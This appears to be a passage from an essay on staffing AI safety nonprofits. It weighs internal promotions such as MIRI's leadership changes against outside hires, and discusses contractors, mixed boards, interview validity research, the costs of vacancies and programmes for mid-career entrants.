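One organization in the second interview study found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. A candidate whose background matched the job less obviously did very well, setting sensible priorities, working thoroughly and showing independent judgement. This agrees with wider research, which finds that years of experience predict performance poorly. However, these results come only from work trials, and the organization had not yet seen any of these people do the job for a year. The study's interviewers doubted whether such tests measure what a post requires. Some of the CVs may also have been misleading.

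Outside managers can also fail because their employer does not know how to use their skills. An interviewee with about 15 years of senior experience in digital products said that organizations could not find any use for that experience. The employer might see this as another experienced person who did not fit in. A clearer job description might have led to a different result, or shown both sides earlier that there was no job.

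The insiders' failures in these studies are less dramatic and probably more common. The organization whose operations staff made decisions like researchers had to correct their work and give them extra training. Another participant described researchers who became managers out of a sense of duty and learned to lead people through outside courses and AI tools. Some of them may have become good at it. When such insiders make mistakes, their colleagues spend hours fixing them, but nobody is likely to write about a hiring mistake, because these people were already on staff and nobody had to announce a hire.

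### Promotion at MIRI

MIRI is the clearest example of an AI safety nonprofit that trained its own leaders. *Malo Bourgon*, MIRI's short biography of its chief executive, records that he joined in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering. He worked as a programme management analyst and became chief operating officer in 2016. MIRI announced that his new duties would include supervising the operations team, planning events, managing the finances and helping with strategy. He became chief executive in 2023, after a trial period of a few months.

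Nate Soares, whom Bourgon replaced, said the change mostly recognized how things already worked. Bourgon had run the institute day to day for years, and Soares gave the example of a rural residence that Bourgon obtained and ran for staff who wanted to leave the cities during the pandemic. In the same announcement, MIRI promoted two more long-serving employees. Alex Vermeer, who had worked with Bourgon for over a decade, became chief operating officer. Jimmy Rintjema, who had worked for the institute since 2015 and gradually taken over personnel and finance, became chief financial officer.

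MIRI based these promotions on years of observing Bourgon's work, and Bourgon was still chief executive when 80,000 Hours published its 2026 guide. The case is some evidence that a committed junior can grow into a senior post, but weaker evidence that insiders learn to manage quickly. Bourgon took about four years to become chief operating officer and about eleven to become chief executive, which is too slow for an organization that needs a head of operations within months.

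Outsiders also can't easily tell how well Bourgon did. Soares mentioned that morale had been low in recent years, and a reader asked why the institute would then want to make existing arrangements official. Bourgon answered that staff were pessimistic about humanity's chances, that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had thought most promising, and that both showed their despair openly. He hoped that his strengths in managing people would help. His explanation is plausible, but his own record was in question. Even an excellent chief operating officer cannot give people hope about AI, so low morale at MIRI is poor evidence either way about its operations.

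In the same announcement, MIRI introduced Gretta Duleba as its communications manager. Duleba had led large software teams at Google and then worked as an independent relationship counsellor, a background much closer to an outside manager's than Bourgon's was. When a reader asked why communications should be so separate from research, the reply was that journalists mostly ask basic questions, such as why people can't simply unplug a dangerous AI, and that answering them takes no research background. This gives a reason to think an outsider could do the job, but the announcement doesn't show how Duleba did it, because MIRI published it before she had had time to succeed or fail.

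### Why successes are easier to find

Employers have good reasons to keep quiet about hires that fail. Naming a former employee could be cruel, and in some cases unlawful. Robinson left sensitive personnel information out of his account of Effective Ventures. People who leave also have reasons to keep quiet. One professional in the second interview study held back criticism of organizations because those organizations also supplied references and were in close contact with other possible employers.

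Even a modest reluctance to discuss failure can distort the record badly. Let *s* be the share of outside hires that succeed, *a* the chance that someone describes a success in public, and *b* the chance that someone describes a failure. Successes then make up this share of the published stories:

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose, with invented percentages, that people describe 40% of successful hires and 5% of failed ones. About 89% of the stories will then be about successes if half of all outside hires succeed, and about 77% if only 30% do. A reader with five or six stories could not tell these two situations apart, so several accounts from pleased employers are weak evidence of how often outside hires work out.

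Insiders' failures also go unreported. MIRI announced an analyst's promotion to chief executive, but nobody publishes a notice when an analyst manages people badly and goes back to research.

None of these accounts has a proper comparison group either. Readers know roughly what happened after someone took a job, but not what would have happened if someone else had taken it.

| Account | What a fair comparison would need |
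|---|---|
| Effective Ventures' finance and legal teams | A similar charity that spent as much on reform but relied on its existing staff |
| EA Serbia's two outreach workers | A similar group that paid two committed members for the same hours |
| The professional who learned the field within weeks | Everyone else who moved into similar posts from outside, including those who soon left |
| Bourgon's rise at MIRI | Other junior staff who joined such nonprofits around 2012, and outside managers who took similar senior posts |

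Before EA Serbia made its two hires, it had trouble attracting members and lacked skilled staff. Any two extra part-time workers would probably have improved its outreach, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hires' professional skill.

Finally, nearly everyone who tells these stories had something at stake. Robinson was judging reforms he had helped to lead. EA Serbia's author had helped make the decision described, Soares was praising a colleague he had chosen to work with for years, and the researchers behind the 2026 interviews were trying to enter the field themselves. Their accounts may still be accurate, and people close to a hire know details that others don't. But there are very few accounts from the staff who worked for these managers and could say whether meetings got shorter or invoices went out on time.

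## Ways of combining experience with commitment

A nonprofit that can't find one person both experienced and committed can try to get these qualities from two people, or it can hire someone who has one and teach them the other. Either way it will need money, or time from people who have little to spare.

### Buying expertise from outside

In a forum discussion about operations staff, one participant suggested a two-tier system. A committed employee on the core team would have a generous budget to hire contractors, who needn't share the mission, for whatever had to be done. Someone who worked in operations replied that a few organizations had tried something similar, and that somebody still has to manage the contractors. This person thought contracting made sense for a well-defined task with a clear deliverable, but that adding a person to a team that just has a problem and wants help often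 makes things worse in the long run.

"Close the accounts by the tenth of each month" is a well-defined task for a contractor, unlike "sort out our finances," which requires the contractor to ask which grants carry restrictions and who can approve spending. The people who can answer are the same staff who wanted to stop thinking about finances. Routine help can be cheap. In 2025 one consultancy offered nonprofits part-time bookkeeping from $300 a month and assistants from $45 an hour. But the staff time spent explaining and checking the work may well cost more than the fee.

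A shared service provider can reduce how much each nonprofit has to explain, because it learns how such organizations work and then serves many of them. Impact Ops started in April 2023 as an "EA-aligned agency" for finance, recruitment, setting up legal entities and similar work. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was an early client. According to Impact Ops' *Lessons learned from two years*, the agency grew from three founders to 11 specialists, supported more than 80 hiring rounds, and had more than 50 active clients, about half of them no more than three years old. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, it built a dashboard that shows how long each fund will last.

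The clients' payments are better evidence than their praise, which is weak evidence because Impact Ops chose which testimonials to print. In 2022 a commenter on the anonymous manager's post suggested that small nonprofits use consultancies, because they need advanced operations skills too rarely to keep an experienced professional interested. The commenter thought the main obstacle was that EA organizations had shown little demand. Impact Ops has since earned more than $1 million in client fees over two years, although it was still repaying its start-up loan and many of its clients work on causes other than AI.

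When Impact Ops advertised for someone to recruit for AI safety organizations (*Senior Recruitment Specialist*, 2026), it required at least five years of recruiting experience and a genuine interest in the field. It said a candidate would "likely" have a network in AI safety or EA, but did not require one. An outside recruiter could therefore get the job and work alongside colleagues who already know the clients.

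An agency can't decide what its client wants, however. It can report that a fund will run out in nine months, but the nonprofit's leaders still have to choose between cutting a project and looking for another grant. Some nonprofits therefore employ one committed specialist to direct the outside experts, as Robinson recommended after Effective Ventures struggled to question its lawyers. The specialist needs enough professional knowledge to notice when advice is too cautious and enough commitment to care. The nonprofit pays a salary on top of the outside fees and still has to find someone with both qualities, though that person doesn't also have to run a large team.

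### Two people, or one person and a teacher

An organisation can avoid searching for one person with both experience and commitment by pairing an experienced newcomer with a junior insider. A former charity director might take over budgets, contracts and staff management, while a programme associate who knows the field reviews the plans and points out where the usual practice would go wrong, such as by inviting the wrong people to a workshop.

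Pairing an experienced manager with a junior associate committed to the mission costs two salaries, which a nonprofit with eight staff may not have. It also requires the associate to contradict a boss with 20 years' experience. The associate is more likely to speak up if the chief executive has named the decisions on which the two must consult each other, such as invitations, hiring and the size of the reserve. The chief executive has to settle any disagreements, and so saves less time than with a single trusted manager.

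An organization that teaches the newcomer directly pays only one salary. Two hours a week for three months takes 26 hours of an overworked director's time. By comparison, three leaders who each interview eight candidates for an hour spend 24 hours between them, mostly on people who never join. The lessons would have to cover real decisions, since the newcomer can read an introduction to AI risk alone. A director could go through last year's budget and explain why the organization turned down a grant. The lessons won't persuade someone who finds the reasoning unconvincing, so the employer has to test for commitment before making the offer.

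The alternative is to hire for commitment and teach management. Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025) records a grant of $227,000 for RAISEimpact, a programme that works with the leaders of AI safety organizations to find what is holding them back and improve how they manage. The grant record has no information on how the organizations fared. Outside advice worked for the Indian weaving firms, but they learned specific practices, such as tracking inventory. A coach can teach a new manager to hold regular one-to-one meetings much faster than they can teach them to foresee that a team of 15 will need another layer of management next year.

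A short assignment lets a nonprofit and a specialist try each other out before committing to a job. In the comments on Marais's account, Mark Aiken suggested that employers turn some of their work into projects, such as asking a personnel specialist to streamline recruitment or a lawyer to review template agreements. Even if no job follows, the nonprofit gets useful work and the specialist is paid while learning about the field. Such projects suit freelancers better than managers with permanent jobs, who would have to resign for three months' work. They also show little about how a person runs a team.

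Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, rejects the division of labour behind most of these arrangements. A member of its team described everyone there as a generalist. At Lightcone's events, anyone may have to set up the venue or prepare the opening session, though one named person is responsible for each task. At a retreat, the whole team spent an hour or two debating whether a forum post was right about language models, and everyone could more or less follow the discussion.

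The team member gave two reasons for working like this. Leaders who said operations wasn't their responsibility often turned out to have an operations disaster they couldn't fix. And an operations hire who doesn't understand the mission may lose interest and leave, after which nobody else knows how to run the organization built around them. The team member advised founders to keep working until they could do the operations job themselves.

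These are one person's observations, and Lightcone is a small team. A generalist who learns payroll for resilience spends hours on it that a bookkeeper would not need, and a charity with 80 staff in three countries can't expect everyone to know employment law. The same person exempted short-term contractors from the argument and thought a co-founder with complementary strengths was excellent. The worry about the shell applies to larger nonprofits too, but written procedures and a deputy who can run the accounts for a month would address much of it.

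### Mixed boards

A board can combine the two qualities more cheaply, because nonprofit trustees are often unpaid and no single trustee has to have both. In a discussion about Effective Ventures, a commenter argued that a board's commitment is roughly that of its median member, because it decides by vote, while its legal or financial knowledge is roughly that of the one or two members who know most, because they can tell the others. A board of nine could therefore have six members chosen mainly for commitment and three mainly for professional skill. Six is one more than a majority requires, so the committed members would still outnumber the others if one left.

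Someone objected that this was brittle, since members get busy, resign or have to sit out decisions because of conflicts of interest. The commenter replied that the three professionals would have a majority only if four of the other six members had to sit out and none of the professionals did. The commenter added that a board with that many conflicts has other problems, and expected the professionals to care about the mission to some degree.

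The objector preferred about three to six deeply engaged trustees, because on a board of nine each person tends to leave the work to the others. Another participant pointed out that a board of three can't legally meet once a member or two is missing. A board of five could have four committed members and one accountant, and it would still have a committed majority if one of the four resigned. One accountant can catch financial errors, but a board that also wants someone to question its strategy will probably need a second professional.

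### Choosing among applicants

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, rechecked decades of research on how well hiring methods predict performance. Earlier researchers had adjusted their results for range restriction. If an employer hires only people who interview well, their interview scores are all similar, so the interview seems to predict performance less well than it would among all the applicants. Raising the estimate to correct for this is reasonable when a study followed applicants. But most studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had picked by some other method, so their scores varied almost as widely as applicants' would. Applying the same large adjustment to these studies made the hiring methods look more predictive than they were.

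The revised figures are lower, and structured interviews come out on top. The last column below assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | Correlation, 1998 summary | Correlation, 2022 revision | Times in 100 that the higher scorer of two is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56 |

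The interview figures come from two large reviews with few studies in common. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues relied on 54 studies, 53 of which tested people already in the job. The correlation for structured interviews varied more between settings. It would fall below .18 in about one setting in ten, compared with .21 for work samples, so work samples are slightly worse on average but a little more dependable. Other personnel researchers have objected that the new estimates are too low because they leave out the adjustment wherever information is missing.

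For an AI safety nonprofit, the most useful comparison is between structured and unstructured interviews. A relaxed conversation about AI risk is unstructured, even if the director is certain afterward that the candidate "gets it". The director could instead ask every finalist about a time when they closed a project they liked, and score the answers against a standard written beforehand.

Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. A nonprofit that plans to teach its new finance director about AI risk should leave the subject out of the work test, because including it would screen out candidates the nonprofit had planned to teach.

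Employers can still apply good hiring methods badly. In the second of the 2026 interview studies, one employer gave a work test that focused on different skills from those emphasised in the job description. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to assess unfamiliar kinds of work, and some interviews relied heavily on AI-generated questions.

### What a long search costs

A special projects post attracted 670 applications. One interviewee said that employers spend 30 seconds on a CV, while an article that the researchers cite gives a figure of about five minutes per candidate. One person would need about five and a half hours to read all 670 applications at the faster speed, or about seven working days at the slower one. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

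In another account, a senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, more than this person would have expected for a higher post in another industry. A different candidate completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who hadn't seen the earlier work. These are candidates' recollections, but the researchers also heard that some employers explicitly prefer leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire.

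Whether that preference makes sense depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose that an empty post costs $20,000 a month in lost work, and a bad hire costs $150,000 in salary, disruption and a second search. Searching for five more months costs $100,000. To be worth it, the longer search must reduce the chance of a bad hire by at least:

5 × $20,000 ÷ $150,000 = 67 percentage points

That would mean going from, say, a 70% chance of a bad hire to 3%. An employer who starts with a 30% chance can't reduce it by that much, even by finding a perfect candidate. But if a bad hire costs $1 million, a 10-point drop is enough, and going from 30% to 20% seems possible.

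The two camps mainly disagree about the cost of a bad hire. Defenders of insiders imagine a chief of staff who nudges the organization towards the wrong projects for two years before anyone notices, for which $1 million may be too low an estimate, while supporters of outside managers imagine someone who does the job poorly and leaves after six months. A commenter on the study who had worked in highly regulated financial and professional services said that employers there largely treat bad hires as a cost of doing business and worry more about leaving posts open. Each view fits some posts. Colleagues would soon notice a bad events manager, so $150,000 might be about right, while a bad chief executive could easily cost more than $1 million.

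The cost of the vacancy matters too, and here the insiders' beliefs work against long searches. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years should think that five months without a head of operations is expensive. The table shows how far five more months of searching must reduce the chance of a bad hire if the vacancy costs three times as much:

| Cost of a bad hire | Vacancy costs $20,000 a month | Vacancy costs $60,000 a month |
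|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 67 points | More than 100, so it can never pay |
| $500,000 | 20 points | 60 points |
| $1 million | 10 points | 30 points |

The calculation also holds only if the extra months give the employer new information about the candidates. A second work sample might do that, but a month spent waiting for a busy director to read the first one costs $20,000 and adds no information, and the best candidate may accept another job in the meantime. One technology professional said in an interview that in the most effective hiring processes they had seen, the employer immediately made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. That works if the candidates who meet the requirements are about equally good, but an employer who stops early may miss one who is far better than the rest.

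An employer can also limit the harm from a bad hire by offering a six-month contract, with a review by people who work under the new manager, and by keeping the largest decisions with the director for the first few months. An experienced manager may dislike both conditions.

Hiring also takes up applicants' time. The researchers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job and only a tenth of them make a serious effort, the serious but unsuccessful applicants still put in about 200 hours. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme in which graduates took a single assessment that every federal agency recognized, then worked for two paid years while both sides judged the fit. The researchers pointed out that the scheme served one employer, while AI safety has many. A few nonprofits could still share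 a first-round test for finance or personnel staff, whose work differs little from one nonprofit to another.

### Jobs that experienced managers would take

Careful selection only helps if good managers apply, and some job descriptions can deter them. The anonymous manager who argued with Shlegeris had read descriptions of senior posts in which more than half the work was setting up processes, and others whose stated purpose, in nearly those words, was to free the existing leaders for strategy. The manager wrote that capable managers see strategy, leadership and coaching as their own strengths, so they take such a description as a sign that the employer doesn't know what it is hiring. Another commenter knew of a senior person who didn't apply for some posts because the work included managing the chief executive's inbox, or because there was no junior colleague to take on routine tasks.

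Shlegeris replied that every job, including his own, involves some chores, and that hiring somebody who refuses to do them causes very serious problems. He found it tricky to tell candidates both that repetitive work wouldn't fill their days and that they would sometimes have to do it. The manager agreed that some chores were unavoidable and objected only to job descriptions that consisted mostly of them.

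An employer could avoid much of this by describing the job specifically. "About a third of your time will go on contracts and payroll until we hire an assistant in the spring" is more informative than "must be willing to get their hands dirty". The employer can also list two or three decisions that the new manager will make, and those that the leaders will keep. Some candidates will withdraw after reading the advertisement, which is better than resigning after four months. If the work is mostly routine, the employer may not need a strategist yet. An investor who commented on the manager's post suggested that the first operations hire could be someone without a degree who had spent 20 or 30 years doing basic operations for small firms.

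Job titles also cause problems. West, who wanted to hire highly skilled generalists, found that "senior" puts off talented young people and that "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests applicants' self-confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names avoided both problems, but West admitted that it meant never hiring from outside their circle. Aiken preferred titles such as "finance specialist", with a precise list of duties. Aiken would apply for an "HR manager" job at a growing organization, but not if the advertisement said the job required expertise in employment rules across several countries.

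Pay and publicity may matter as much as wording. The operations worker who warned about managing contractors said their organization had attracted many very qualified candidates from outside EA, probably in part because it paid competitively and advertised widely. They estimated that ordinary operations experience was directly relevant to 90% of their daily work, though the other 10% may include the decisions that worry insiders most.

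### Programmes for mid-career entrants

Some experienced people are already trying to enter the field, which can take hundreds of hours. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes the job search of its author, who had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024, the author had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 job applications and meetings with about 140 people, and was still looking in March 2025.

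Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on reducing AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Successif career advising 2024* (2024) records a grant of $1,149,000 over two years for this work. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions and what to expect* reports more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 people and recommends networking over mass applications, because some posts attract more than a thousand applicants. One client had about 100 conversations before a referral led to a suitable job. Another volunteered for four organizations that had not advertised for help and ended up on an advisory board. Successif says that most clients found its approach helpful in making the move, but it gives no placement rate, so readers cannot calculate the grant's cost per hire.

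High Impact Professionals publishes results for its six-week online course, in which experienced people plan a career change in small groups. In a funding proposal, *Impact Accelerator Program*, it reported that 38 of 143 participants (27%) had moved into "high-impact" careers and another 70 were taking concrete steps such as skilled volunteering. Across all its activities, it counted 36 career changes in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025, when it had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time core staff. It removed a few earlier career changes from its count because they hadn't gone ahead, which makes the rest somewhat more credible.

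These results are weak evidence about senior posts in AI safety. The 38 include people who joined the Malaria Consortium or founded companies to donate the profits, as well as some who joined AI safety organizations such as MATS. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, was impressed by an earlier version of the figures but asked what "high-impact" meant. There is also no comparison group, and people who give up six weeks of evenings to plan a career change are more likely than most to make one anyway.

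Another commenter, Tony Gao, asked whether more people already wanted such jobs than there were jobs. If so, each placement may just take a post from someone else. Nina Friedrich, who runs High Impact Professionals, answered that employers still struggle to find exceptional senior people, and that the best candidate is often much stronger than the next. That would justify adding one more applicant to a crowded round, provided the newcomer is the best and the employer can tell. Friedrich added that participants also start organizations and join boards, so they don't all compete for the same vacancies.
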